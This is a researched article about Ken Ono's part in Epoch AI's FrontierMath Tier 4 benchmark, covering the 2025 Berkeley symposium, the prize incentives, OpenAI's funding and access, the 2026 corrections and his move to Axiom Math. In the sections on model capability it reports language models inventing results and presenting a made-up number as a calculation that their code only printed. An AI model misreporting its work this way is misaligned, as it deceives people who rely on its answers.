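# Ken Ono and FrontierMath's Research-Level Problems

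## What FrontierMath is and why Ono joined it

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI uses to measure how well AI models do mathematics. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. It then began building a harder addition, Tier 4, and on 17 and 18 May 2025 it brought several dozen mathematicians to Berkeley, California, to finish it. Ken Ono, a number theorist then at the University of Virginia, went to write problems and judge other people's.

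Researchers call a fixed test of this kind a benchmark. Every model gets the same tasks, so people can compare the scores. The models here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence, and they write answers by repeatedly predicting the next word. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the best of the older language models solved less than 2 percent of the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI first gave them. By April 2025, o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month, could solve around 20 percent.

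Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may write out its reasoning and run Python code, and must then submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns zero, regardless of the model's reasoning.

This is an odd way to test mathematics, where the usual product is a proof. Evan Chen, who has helped to mark the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best high-school students, explained the choice in a blog post, *FrontierMath*, written as vEnhance (2024). Chen wrote that contest organizers want problems that need a creative idea but little calculation and no specialist knowledge, since contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two. Its problems are meant for a solver with a computer and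 a library, so the answer can be a number that the solver reaches only by finding the right idea and turning it into an algorithm. Chen granted that this does not fully replace a proof, because a solver can sometimes work out small cases, spot a pattern and guess, though Chen thought the organizers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems that allowed it. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań who wrote for Tier 4, told Research in Poland (2025) that the answer to his problem was supposed to be a very large number, so that no model could hit on it by accident.

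The four tiers run in order of difficulty. Tiers 1-3, the base set, start with undergraduate problems and end with what Epoch AI currently describes as "exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student". Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Scientific American also used "research-level" for the third tier, so the boundary isn't sharp, and the time an expert needs is probably a better guide. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the harder ones take days. Tier 4 problems can take weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Naskręcki's documented solution fills 13 dense pages, and he doubted that any mathematician alive could solve all the problems in the tier.

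Whoever writes a research-level problem for Tier 4 has to know the answer, so that the model's answer can be checked against it. Epoch AI keeps unsolved questions in a separate collection, Open Problems. Tier 4 had 50 problems when Epoch AI completed it. A revision in June 2026 reduced it to 43 and left the base set at 295.

### Ono's work for Epoch AI

Ono has worked in number theory, the study of the whole numbers, for about thirty years and has written more than 240 papers. In 2024, Ono, William Craig and Jan-Willem van Ittersum published infinitely many new equations whose solutions are exactly the prime numbers. Ono says the first hints of those formulas came from computers.

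Ono began working for Epoch AI in 2024, the year before the invitation to Berkeley with which press accounts of his part in FrontierMath tend to open. His CV lists the job as "Epoch AI, Freelance Mathematician ('24-'26)" but gives no details, so it is unclear whether he contributed to Tiers 1-3. His work in 2024 very likely had to do with FrontierMath, though, because that year Epoch AI hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, for the new benchmark and then announced it. Before the May 2025 symposium, Ono and the Caltech mathematician Sergei Gukov also recorded a conversation on AI in mathematics, described on Epoch AI's event page, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, as the institute's "first math chat".

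That page also names Ono as the number theory judge on a panel of five. The other four covered topology (Gukov), analysis (Paata Ivanisvili), combinatorics (Igor Pak) and algebraic geometry (Ravi Vakil). Epoch AI asked each judge to assess the problems in one field, including those that mathematicians had written for Tier 4 before the meeting. It also asked the panel to speak to the participants about the rigor and diversity of the whole set, and to give an award for the best problem. For the award, the judges were to consider originality, depth and how long they expected each problem to remain unsolved by AI.

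Ono also wrote problems. He told Scientific American about one he devised and gave to o4-mini during the weekend, and in an interview at the symposium he spoke of "the problems that we are writing". He did not say in these interviews whether any of his problems ended up in the finished tier. Scientific American called him "a leader and judge at the meeting", which is a fair description of his role there but would overstate his role in the project, since Ono himself referred to Glazer as the head of the whole enterprise.

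### The reasons he gave

Ono explained his reason most directly in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), almost a year after the event. He said he had gone in "very skeptical" that AI could help with mathematical research. Older releases of ChatGPT had ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Then, "last year", language models came close to gold-medal level on Olympiad problems, and "many mathematicians took notice and figured we should engage".

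The dates do not quite fit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level Olympiad results in July 2025, two months after the symposium, so those results cannot have drawn anyone to Berkeley in May. Seewoo Lee, one of the very few graduate students at the meeting, wrote in August that three or four models had claimed gold at that summer's contest, in *What should we do as mathematicians with AI?* (2025). But Ono said "close to", which describes an older result fairly well. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored at silver-medal level, one point short of gold. The match is loose, because these were specialized systems rather than chatbots and the year was 2024. Ono probably confused the two summers. If he meant the silver medal, it came early enough that it could have been a reason he first took on work for Epoch AI.

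The broader claim, that the models had improved too fast to ignore, is better supported, because Ono made it at the time and without mentioning the Olympiad. Five or six hours into the symposium, he gave the interview that became Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?* He said that three years earlier, language models got things wrong that a five-year-old could get right. Now mathematicians were asking them questions on which a PhD student "wouldn't even know where to start to look". Scores on FrontierMath's base set had also jumped from under 2 percent to around 20 percent before the meeting, and anyone working for Epoch AI was well placed to hear of it.

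In the same interview, Ono said that he already used AI in his research. ChatGPT helped him fill gaps in his knowledge of the literature, and he was increasingly using AI "as a discovery tool", with the work on primes as his example of what computers could turn up. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that he doubted, that very morning, that AI could be useful for research at all. A narrower doubt would fit both statements. SwimSwam's *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia To Work For AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal interview from December 2025, describes Ono as having followed AI for years, impressed by how it handled problems it had already seen but unconvinced that it could solve new ones creatively. On that reading, he went to Berkeley as a user of these tools who did not expect original mathematics from them. He made the broader claim in 2026, when he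 was working at an AI company, Axiom Math, and people looking back tend to exaggerate how much their views have changed.

In the Physics Today interview, Ono expresses scepticism in the first person singular but attributes the decision to engage to "many mathematicians" and "we". He can report what colleagues told him at the symposium, but Epoch AI had chosen the participants from among people willing to come. Scientific American counted 30 of them and Lee between 30 and 40. Vakil's place on the panel is perhaps slightly better evidence of the profession's views, since Vakil was president of the American Mathematical Society, but a few dozen volunteers cannot show what mathematicians at large had concluded about AI in the spring of 2025.

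Those volunteers had other inducements too. Epoch AI offered accepted participants what it called a generous travel stipend, and expected each of them to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. Colleagues in nearby fields would then help make the problem harder. Participants could earn money for problems that o4-mini failed to solve, and an OpenAI engineer gave them a year of ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month and which Lee had not wanted to pay for. Ono lists none of this among his reasons, but he did notice how the subscription affected the people around him. Epoch AI had proposed that they treat the model as an opponent, but within hours, he said, he could see their eyes light up at the thought of a "copilot".

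Other contributors have given more personal accounts of taking part. Lee had several problem ideas for the earlier tiers but misread an email from Epoch AI and missed the chance to submit them, so the symposium was a second chance. Lee valued getting a first real look at the paid models and learning where they helped, above all in finding papers, and where they failed. Naskręcki said he was invited and put everything he had learned in his years of study and work into a single problem. He called the result "essentially my buried scientific work", since a mathematician who writes for a secret test gives up publishing the result. He saw the benefit in what the test could measure. Once a model can solve most of the set, he said, "we can say that we have a model that is a truly good mathematician". This is close to Epoch AI's own purpose for Tier 4, which is to measure progress towards AI that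 can do research by itself.

Ono has described the purpose less consistently. In a profile for the University of Virginia, Wardah Kamran wrote that Ono considered reducing AI's errors his most important work, and quoted him on the need "to teach AI to check its own work". But a benchmark does not teach a model anything, and it stops being a valid test if a model trains on its problems. Ono may have meant that developers could learn what to fix from the scores and failures, or the profile may have conflated separate interests of his (it also calls Epoch AI "a company funded by OpenAI", but Epoch AI is a nonprofit, and OpenAI paid for the benchmark). At the symposium he instead stressed understanding the models, and said the group was studying the written records of their attempts as well as asking them questions. The same question asked five times could produce five different attempts, and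 he thought people should worry if they did not know why.

Ono's job at the University of Virginia also gave him a reason to look closely at the newest models, whatever they scored at an Olympiad, though he never cited this as his motive for joining. He was then the provost's adviser on science and engineering, and he told Epoch AI's interviewer that AI had "essentially dominated" his work for the university, which had spent about two and a half years discussing how to prepare for it.

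Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that many contributors to the first version did not know an AI company was behind it. By the time of the symposium, the event website acknowledged OpenAI's financial support, so the mathematicians who went to Berkeley could find out about it before they accepted.

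## How the hardest problems were commissioned, checked and paid for

In January 2025, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI, which had already paid for the 300 problems of the base set, had also commissioned a harder set, which became Tier 4. Aravind Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, described the recruitment of problem writers with input from Ravi Vakil and four other mathematicians. Epoch AI offered research mathematicians money for problems of a particular type, but many didn't know the sender and dismissed the offer as not credible, or had no interest in the money. To speed things up, Epoch AI organized the symposium and advertised it on social media and by email. Some of those who replied had an interview with Glazer and had to produce a trial problem. Most of the people who came were from California.

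### From a draft to a finished problem

Authors built their problems on techniques from their own research, within three rules that Asok lists. The answer had to be definite and checkable by computer, such as a large whole number. It also had to be "guessproof", meaning that no one could realistically find it by luck or by trying every possibility. If the solution needed heavy computation, the author had to supply scripts that started only from standard knowledge of the field and finished in under an hour on standard hardware.

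Most participants had written a problem before they reached Berkeley, but few knew what a model would find easy. They spent most of the first day finding out, by giving their drafts to the models and reading transcripts of the attempts. Sometimes a model reached the right answer by solving a much simpler, related problem. For example, a question might ask how many members of a large family pass some subtle test, when every member happens to pass. A model that ignores the test and just counts the family gets the right number. Asok would probably fail a student for this, but FrontierMath's scoring awards the point, so the author had to remove the shortcut or drop the problem.

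Authors got help from colleagues in the same field. Scientific American reported that the 30 attendees worked in groups of six, which makes five groups, one for each of the judges' fields. The colleagues' advice mattered partly because a problem's wording could change how a model responded. Algebraic geometers, for example, can often state a question in terms of either shapes or the algebra that describes them, and they move easily between the two. Asok reports that a model could respond differently when a problem was restated this way, so an author could perhaps make a problem harder for a model without making it harder for a mathematician.

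Ono and the other judges then considered the problems' originality, depth and resistance to AI. Epoch AI set these criteria for the best-problem award, not for entry. Resistance to AI, unlike the other two, required a forecast about technology rather than a judgment about mathematics. It worried everyone, because the organizers kept telling participants to write for future models. Asok recalls that if a transcript showed a model coming close, people feared that the next one would succeed.

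It is less clear how a problem got from the judges into the finished tier. Epoch AI describes the problems as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians" but doesn't describe the vetting. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates the completed set to 1 July 2025, about six weeks after the symposium. Epoch AI published two of the 50 problems as examples and kept the other 48 private for testing models.

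### Answers, not proofs

Epoch AI's rules let a model read and write up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) while it works on a problem. The model can also run code, but each run has to finish within 30 seconds, and so does the Python function it submits to return its answer. An author's scripts could take an hour, so a model may need a faster method than the author's, or have to split the calculation into pieces.

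Computer-checked answers let Epoch AI test models at scale without asking people to read a proof each time, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Epoch AI gave this explanation when it introduced Open Problems, its separate collection of unsolved questions, but the same reasoning applies to Tier 4, where few people could check a model's full solution.

The format excludes much of what mathematicians do. Problems can't ask for a proof that something holds in every case, because the answer wouldn't be a number. Yes-or-no answers can be checked, but a model can guess them half the time. Tier 4 also can't include unsolved questions, or the parts of research that have no single right answer, such as finding a useful definition, explaining why a known result is true or deciding which question deserves years of work. Asok adds that researchers often don't know in advance whether a problem has a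 solution within reach, and learning that it does can make a great difference. The Tier 4 test gives a model that information from the start.

These limits affect some fields more than others. One geometer at the symposium found it quite difficult to write "interesting" problems within them. Number theorists like Ono probably had an easier time, since so many of their questions already have whole-number answers. Asok writes that participants mostly saw their job as producing suitable problems, not research problems, and that many said a model could solve theirs without understanding anything. "Research-level" therefore describes the knowledge that Tier 4 demands better than it describes the work.

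### Secrecy and prize money

Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement that, according to Scientific American, required them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal. The aim was to prevent contamination, which occurs when test problems or answers leak into a model's training data. Ordinary email was a risk because a language model might scan it and learn from it. Asok plays this down, saying that the agreement covered only information about the problems and that the meeting was not "secret" in any clandestine sense.

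As a precaution, participants kept their problems out of email, but they typed them into ChatGPT on accounts that an OpenAI engineer had given them. Seewoo Lee wrote in *What should we do as mathematicians with AI?* that they used its temporary mode, which keeps chats out of the user's history, "to ensure that OpenAI does not cheat on it". That safeguard works only if OpenAI honors it, but participants could hardly test an OpenAI model on a problem without showing it the problem.

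Each participant received a $1,500 stipend, according to Asok, plus travel and lodging. Scientific American reported a prize of $7,500 for each problem o4-mini could not solve. The group found ten such problems, which comes to $75,000 at that rate.

The prize had a sensible purpose, since a problem that current models already solve can't measure much future progress. But it paid authors when one particular model failed, and a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with a problem's depth. An author who watches o4-mini for two days will notice some of its weaknesses, such as phrasing that misleads it or a kind of calculation it often gets wrong, and can earn the money by targeting one of them. The next model may not have the same weakness. The prize also makes comparisons between models less fair. If authors keep the problems that o4-mini fails and rework those it solves, o4-mini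 is bound to do badly on the finished set, while an equally able model with other weaknesses may do better. The instruction to write for future models and the best-problem award gave authors reasons not to target o4-mini's weaknesses, but it's hard to say how much these mattered compared with $7,500.

A wrong answer key is a more serious danger. If the author's answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail, and the problem appears very hard. Under the prize rule as reported, the author would receive the same reward for this problem as for one that is actually hard.

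### OpenAI's money and access

Epoch AI's contract for the base set barred it from publicly naming OpenAI without the company's permission. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI gave it only in time for the December unveiling of o3, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI said then that o3 had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath.

A contractor then complained publicly that Epoch AI had not told contributors about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, as David Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. In its full statement later that January, Epoch AI admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, and that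 it should have told them systematically.

According to the same statement, OpenAI owns the 300 problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the set and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted the company to say whether it had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly". In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticized the 50 held-out problems that Epoch AI was relying on for independent tests. He pointed out that OpenAI would still receive the questions and could pay mathematicians to answer them. He compared the company to a rich pupil who sees the exam early and hires help, while the other pupils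 see it on the day.

Epoch AI replied that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems. Glazer personally believed that the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, though he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Romer thought this was naive, because in a race to dominate a market a lie only has to last until the race is over. He predicted that OpenAI would never allow the test. That prediction seems to have been wrong, since Epoch AI later published its own results for OpenAI's models. They differed from OpenAI's results, and Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

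For Tier 4, Epoch AI arranged stronger protection than a verbal promise. It said on the symposium's website that OpenAI would not see every problem. Of the 48 private problems in the original tier, OpenAI has 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. This answers Romer's main objection, since OpenAI can't hire people to solve problems it doesn't have. Some risk remains, because Epoch AI has to send a problem to a model to test it, and the company that runs the model could in principle recover the problem from its records. To limit this risk, Epoch AI ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's servers "for data security".

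The held-out problems also make it possible to look for signs of cheating. If OpenAI had trained on its 28 Tier 4 problems, its models should do better on those than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has and 55 percent of those it doesn't. On the base set, it solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI has and 42 percent of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Tier 4 has so few problems that only a large effect would show up, but its results give no sign that access raised the score.

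Comparing scores on OpenAI's share of the problems with scores on the held-out problems would miss a more indirect advantage. OpenAI could test experimental models on its share as often as it liked and keep whatever changes raised the score. Those changes might well improve performance on the held-out problems too, so no gap would appear, but OpenAI would still have had a measuring tool that its competitors lacked. Epoch AI chose a more even arrangement for Open Problems, where it sells any party access to the programs that check answers.

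Ono appears to have said nothing in public about OpenAI's funding. He didn't mention it to Scientific American or to Physics Today, whose interviewer introduced FrontierMath as a project supported by a nonprofit. He told Physics Today that he doesn't mind when companies train models on the papers he shares freely online, but that he expects payment for his commercial books, one of which is part of a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic. He may see selling a test problem to Epoch AI as a similarly fair trade, though that is a guess. As a freelance consultant on a project that OpenAI paid for, he also had an indirect financial interest.

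### The June 2026 corrections

In January 2026, Epoch AI announced that errors involving two Tier 4 problems had affected earlier scores. Its grading program for one problem had rejected correct answers, including one from GPT-5 Pro and several from versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem's statement contained an error. Epoch AI also fixed a misstated public example from the base set. Several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

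A much larger, AI-assisted review followed. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. After that review, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 12 June that 42 percent of the benchmark's problems had "small but critical errors". In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the 50 had been faulty. Every model's score rose, since some models had been losing points for correct answers. By 17 November, Epoch AI had listed no further corrections.

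Epoch AI's notices don't name the model that helped or describe the typical mistake. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary that cites no sources, attributes many of the errors to lost minus signs, off-by-one counts and slips in turning a correct solution into checking code. It also says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of them. The kinds of error it lists fit Epoch AI's phrase "small but critical", but the commentary is weak evidence.

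The $7,500 prize probably wasn't the main cause of the errors. Epoch AI had finished the base set before o4-mini came out, yet it corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in that set, or 43 percent, compared with 38 percent in Tier 4. But it removed 14 percent of Tier 4 outright, compared with less than 2 percent of the base set. Perhaps more of the Tier 4 errors were in the mathematics itself, and fixing them would have meant writing new problems.

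Secrecy is a more likely explanation for errors in both sets. Some readers of a published theorem find mistakes in it, but a secret problem is seen only by its author and the few colleagues and reviewers who look at it closely. Asok, explaining why people believed the models' answers, notes that mathematicians often accept a solution from someone of sufficient status without going through the details. That habit may also have protected the authors' answers from scrutiny. Originality was hard to check too. GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to solve one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and Epoch AI says the problem's author had never heard of the preprint.

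In May 2025, when a model disagreed with the answer key, it looked as if the model had failed, which was what the authors hoped to see. A year later, the models were good enough that a disagreement could be a reason to check the key. Epoch AI's list of changes gives totals for each tier but not for each field, so it doesn't show how many of the 19 faulty problems were in number theory, the field Ono judged.

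## Ono's account of the May 2025 meeting and what it changed for him

Ono first described the symposium in an interview that Epoch AI filmed during the event. He was still describing it in 2026, when he worked for an AI company. His accounts largely agree on the events but differ in how capable he makes the model sound and what he concludes.

### The first afternoon

When Epoch AI interviewed Ono, o4-mini had not yet solved the problem that made the meeting famous, but he was already enthusiastic. He expected people to talk that summer about the models' scores on the new tier, but thought "the bigger deal" might be mathematicians going home and using AI as a copilot. Programs had found new openings in chess and new strategies in Go, and he wanted the same power for mathematics.

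Epoch AI had asked participants to treat the model as an opponent. Understandably, that framing didn't last, because mathematicians trying to beat a model have to question it for hours about their own specialty and read its attempts closely enough to find its mistakes. Meanwhile, the model finds papers and tries calculations, as a research assistant would. In the transcripts Ono read, a couple of pages of very well-informed work might include a mistake that the model went back and corrected, followed by a few lines of Chinese or some French mixed with formulas. "I feel like I'm talking to a graduate student," he said.

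Ono was less comfortable with AI outside research. He sat on an advisory board of the US National Security Agency and said its members were "really worried" about misinformation and about losing control of basic infrastructure. He was also "deeply worried" about universities, though he expected both good and bad effects there.

His unease about getting different attempts at the same question came from an older view of computers. Five years earlier, he said, he would have told anyone that a program given the same input always carries out the same steps. Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and developers usually have the software pick among the likely words partly at random, so two attempts can diverge early. Ono's worry makes more sense if it is about the probabilities themselves, since nobody can fully explain why a model favors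 one approach over another.

Near the end, the interviewer asked how fast he wanted AI to progress, on a scale from zero (stop it entirely) to ten (accelerate as quickly as possible). Ono said it would be naive to "plow on full speed ahead" without guardrails, and he ruled out both ten and one. He settled on "maybe seven", on the condition that groups working on AI safety had a real say when policymakers made decisions. His example was Constellation, the research institute where they were filming.

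### The o4-mini episode

A few weeks after the meeting, Scientific American published the story that spread. By Saturday night, Ono was frustrated that the model kept solving the group's problems. He gave it one of his own, in number theory, and watched it work for about ten minutes. It spent the first two finding and reading the related literature. Then it wrote that it wanted to try a simpler "toy" version first, to learn. A few minutes later it wrote that it was ready for the full problem, and five minutes after that it gave a correct solution, adding, "No citation necessary because the mystery number was computed by me!" Early on Sunday, Ono alerted the other participants on Signal. "That's what a scientist does," he told the magazine. "That's frightening."

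Ono said that experts would recognize the problem as "an open question in number theory". An open question is normally one that nobody has answered, and Tier 4 can't include those. If nobody knew the answer, it's also hard to see how anyone could have confirmed the model's number so quickly. Most likely, Ono had worked out the answer and not published it, so the question was open to other experts but not to him. That fits both his wording and the magazine's description of the task, which was to devise problems that their writers could solve and the model couldn't. Or he may have used the phrase loosely, since he also called the problem "a good Ph.D.-level problem". On either reading, o4-mini did not answer a question that had defeated mathematicians, though many readers will have understood that it did.

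Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill* (2025), a blog post from that June, repeated the phrase without comment. Ono gave the blog a more detailed summary of the model's solution, so he evidently stood by the story. But the blog's account of the ten minutes came from Scientific American, which got it from Ono, so he is the only source for it.

A smaller doubt is which model Ono was describing. In the filmed interview, he said that "the pro version of ChatGPT" made people's eyes light up, but that subscription let users choose among several models. The model in the Saturday night episode was probably o4-mini, since Scientific American and, later, Physics Today both name it, and the prize money depended on beating it. Other models in the subscription may have contributed to the excitement that afternoon.

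Scientific American also reported that the group eventually found ten problems that the model couldn't solve. These came from a single weekend and were added to problems that authors had written earlier, so they are only part of Tier 4, and only part of what the world's mathematicians could come up with. We can't calculate o4-mini's success rate from them, because the magazine didn't report how many problems the group tried.

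### How good the model was

Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, who took up AI earlier than most mathematicians, was at least as impressed as Ono. He told Scientific American that o4-mini was doing what "a very, very good graduate student would be doing", and more. He also joked that it had mastered "proof by intimidation", because it stated everything so confidently that people would be scared to doubt it. Ono shared the worry that people would trust its results too much.

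Others who had tried the model were less enthusiastic. Greg Burnham, now a researcher at Epoch AI, reviewed o4-mini and the larger o3 when OpenAI released them in April 2025. He called them an incremental step in mathematics, more reliable at what earlier models could already do and about level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician, tested the new models on real work that same month. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* describes him as "sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic". The models would have passed Litt's exam, perhaps with an A, and they were good at using software to search for examples. But their comments on his latest paper included made-up results, and all their proofs of some basic steps in another paper had fatal flaws. For one difficult theorem, a model correctly cited the original result but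 then gave a nonsensical sketch of the proof. On another question, it presented a made-up number as the result of a calculation, but the code it wrote only printed that number.

That last failure is a reason to be wary of any "mystery number" that a model says it computed. Ono's case is stronger if he had his own answer to compare, which seems likely. Even then, a right number doesn't guarantee right reasoning. In Aravind Asok's account of the symposium, models sometimes got the right answer by solving an easier problem. But Ono did watch the model's working as it appeared, and it struck him as real reasoning.

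The sceptics and the enthusiasts may disagree less than they seem to. Burnham compared o4-mini with models a few months older, while Ono, in the filmed interview, was looking back three years to chatbots that made mistakes a five-year-old wouldn't. Litt mostly asked for proofs and explanations, while the symposium's problems required numerical answers. Ono also told reporters about the attempt that had shaken him, which is unlikely to have been typical.

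His later description is much closer to Litt's. In April 2026 he told Physics Today that o4-mini might get a research-level problem wrong, but "it said the right things and it knew the right papers". He said a conversation with a beginning graduate student would take three or four months, maybe a year, to reach that level. In 2025 he had said that such models were in some ways "already outperforming most of our best graduate students in the world". Both descriptions could be true of a model that solved one of his problems and mishandled others. But his emphasis has moved from the model's reasoning to its knowledge of the literature. Seewoo Lee, who found the models most helpful for finding papers, had said much the same in the summer of 2025.

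In a 2026 video, Ono recalled that at FrontierMath "for the first time, I struggled to create questions that ChatGPT would get wrong". YesPress' write-up of the video, *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine*, presented this as simple failure. The ten problems show that the group as a whole did not fail, even if Ono did. YesPress also described him as one of a few scientists who had access to these systems months before everyone else, but OpenAI had released o4-mini a month before the symposium, and anyone could pay for the subscription that the participants got free.

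### The summer of 2025 and Axiom Math

Ono told Physics Today that he was depressed in June and July 2025. He said the model had read all his papers, his "bread and butter" seemed to be a few keystrokes away, and his next work would draw largely on ideas he had been thinking about for thirty years. He took some comfort in the last 3 to 5 percent of the effort on a theorem, where a mathematician has to find an elegant new argument or do a hard calculation that a model can't look up. But he then wondered whether his career had been reduced to finding problems where that last part was all he could contribute.

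Ono explained his renewed hope by saying that crafting solutions takes 90 percent of a mathematician's mental effort but fills perhaps a third of a paper. The rest restates or frames what people already know, and AI can take over much of that, along with routine minor proofs and the search for references. This is hard to reconcile with his other estimate, that only the last 3 to 5 percent is out of AI's reach. On that estimate AI threatens nearly everything he does, but if 90 percent of the thinking is still his, it mostly saves him time writing. The figures are rough and may measure different things. Still, he doesn't mention any new evidence about the models that would explain why he became more hopeful, so he seems to have changed his mind about which part of the work mattered.

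According to SwimSwam, Ono reacted badly at first and then had "an epiphany" that the models offered "a different way of doing math". But he had said something very similar on the first afternoon in Berkeley, before the gloom began, when he called AI a copilot and said that he used it to discover things. He probably started out enthusiastic, took fright on Saturday night, had a bad summer, and then returned to his original view. The later interviews leave out the first stage, which makes his change of mind seem simpler. Alternatively, he may have been describing other people's excitement that afternoon, and only later had to work out what a copilot meant for his own job.

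Ono was able to act on this view because his former student Carina Hong had founded an AI company, Axiom Math, in March 2025. Hong wanted to build an "AI mathematician" that can reason from known results, propose new ones and check its own proofs. By December the company had raised $64 million. Ono announced on Facebook that he and his wife were taking leave for "a wild math + AI adventure", according to VnExpress' *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*, and he became Axiom's founding mathematician. He explains to its engineers how mathematicians work, and says he can't write the code himself. He planned to keep supervising his Virginia students remotely.

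The symposium was only one of the reasons. Ono had several offers from Silicon Valley, and SwimSwam reported that he feared cuts to federal research funding. He had also begun to question whether writing another 20 papers that only people in his field would read was the best way he could serve science.

### His stake in the company

Physics Today first reported Ono as saying that he had no equity in Axiom, but corrected the article two days later after he clarified that he owns shares. The size of his stake isn't public, but investors valued the company at $1.6 billion in early 2026, so even a small stake could be worth a lot. He says his salary is similar to what Virginia paid him. His CV lists freelance work for Epoch AI until 2026, which suggests that for a while he worked both for a company building mathematical AI and for the institute that tests it.

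Axiom's main product translates ordinary proofs into Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics, and checks that every step follows. Demand for it depends on people believing both that language models are powerful enough to use everywhere and that they make too many mistakes to go unchecked. Ono's remarks since he joined tend to support both beliefs. He told Physics Today that language models are "the most awesome librarians", but that nobody wants a librarian for a neurosurgeon. In the video, he says that knowledge has become easy to get and hard to verify. In Hoo You Know's *Ken Ono*, a newsletter interview, he said that he used to justify pure mathematics by its beauty and truth, and now points out that mathematicians' insistence on proof is "exactly what we need" for teaching models to check their work.

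In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Ono told Axios (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026) that this was an "exciting development" and that Axiom's work was "complementary, but different", because Axiom pairs readable proofs with machine-checkable ones. He also said that Axiom's system had sometimes taken an open research problem and produced a complete verified proof on its own in about 24 hours. Ono was representing Axiom and comparing its product with a rival's. The proofs require less trust than his description of the product, since anyone with the software can check a Lean proof.

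None of this shows that Ono is insincere. He worried about people trusting o4-mini too much in the spring of 2025, before he had any known tie to Axiom, and he has since described what it did more modestly, whereas someone selling a product would usually exaggerate more over time. His 2025 statements are still the better evidence of what happened in Berkeley, though Epoch AI was paying him then. His general comparisons between language models and verification tools deserve more skepticism. His stated worries have also narrowed. In 2025 he talked about misinformation and lost control of infrastructure, but in the 2026 interviews he talks mostly about unchecked mistakes, the danger that Axiom sells a remedy for. Different interviewers asked different questions, so he may not have changed his mind.

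Ono has become more pessimistic about the future of mathematicians. At the symposium he said that researchers would never be obsolete, because AI "doesn't know how to generate good questions". In April 2026 he still thought this was "not the end of mathematics". On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in the field. Two days later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley, that they might be entering a profession "that might not even exist", or one very different from what they expected, and that they needed to brace themselves.

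Ono's job at Axiom gives him a reason to talk up the change, but people with no connection to the company were saying similar things that week. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he expected never again to prove a theorem because anyone needed the proof. Ono's job had more effect on how his audience heard him, since he was warning them about a technology he had left the university to help build. They interrupted every slide with questions. When he said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid the future the students feared, one of them, hands trembling, asked, "What are you doing? What is your 'very best'?" Quanta's article doesn't give Ono's answer, and theHigherGeometer (2026), who posted the exchange on a social network for mathematicians the day after the article came out, wanted to know what it was.

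## What Ono says makes a problem hard for AI, and how his judgement has held up

When Epoch AI's interviewer asked Ono what makes a problem hard for AI, he said it was "very difficult to predict". Earlier that day, Glazer had run a small survey to see whether the mathematicians could guess which problems were hard for the models, and Ono said, "We're not very good at that."

He gave no figures, and the survey's timing weakens the result. Glazer ran it within the first five or six hours of the symposium, when few participants knew what a model would find easy. People who had spent a year reading transcripts might have guessed much better.

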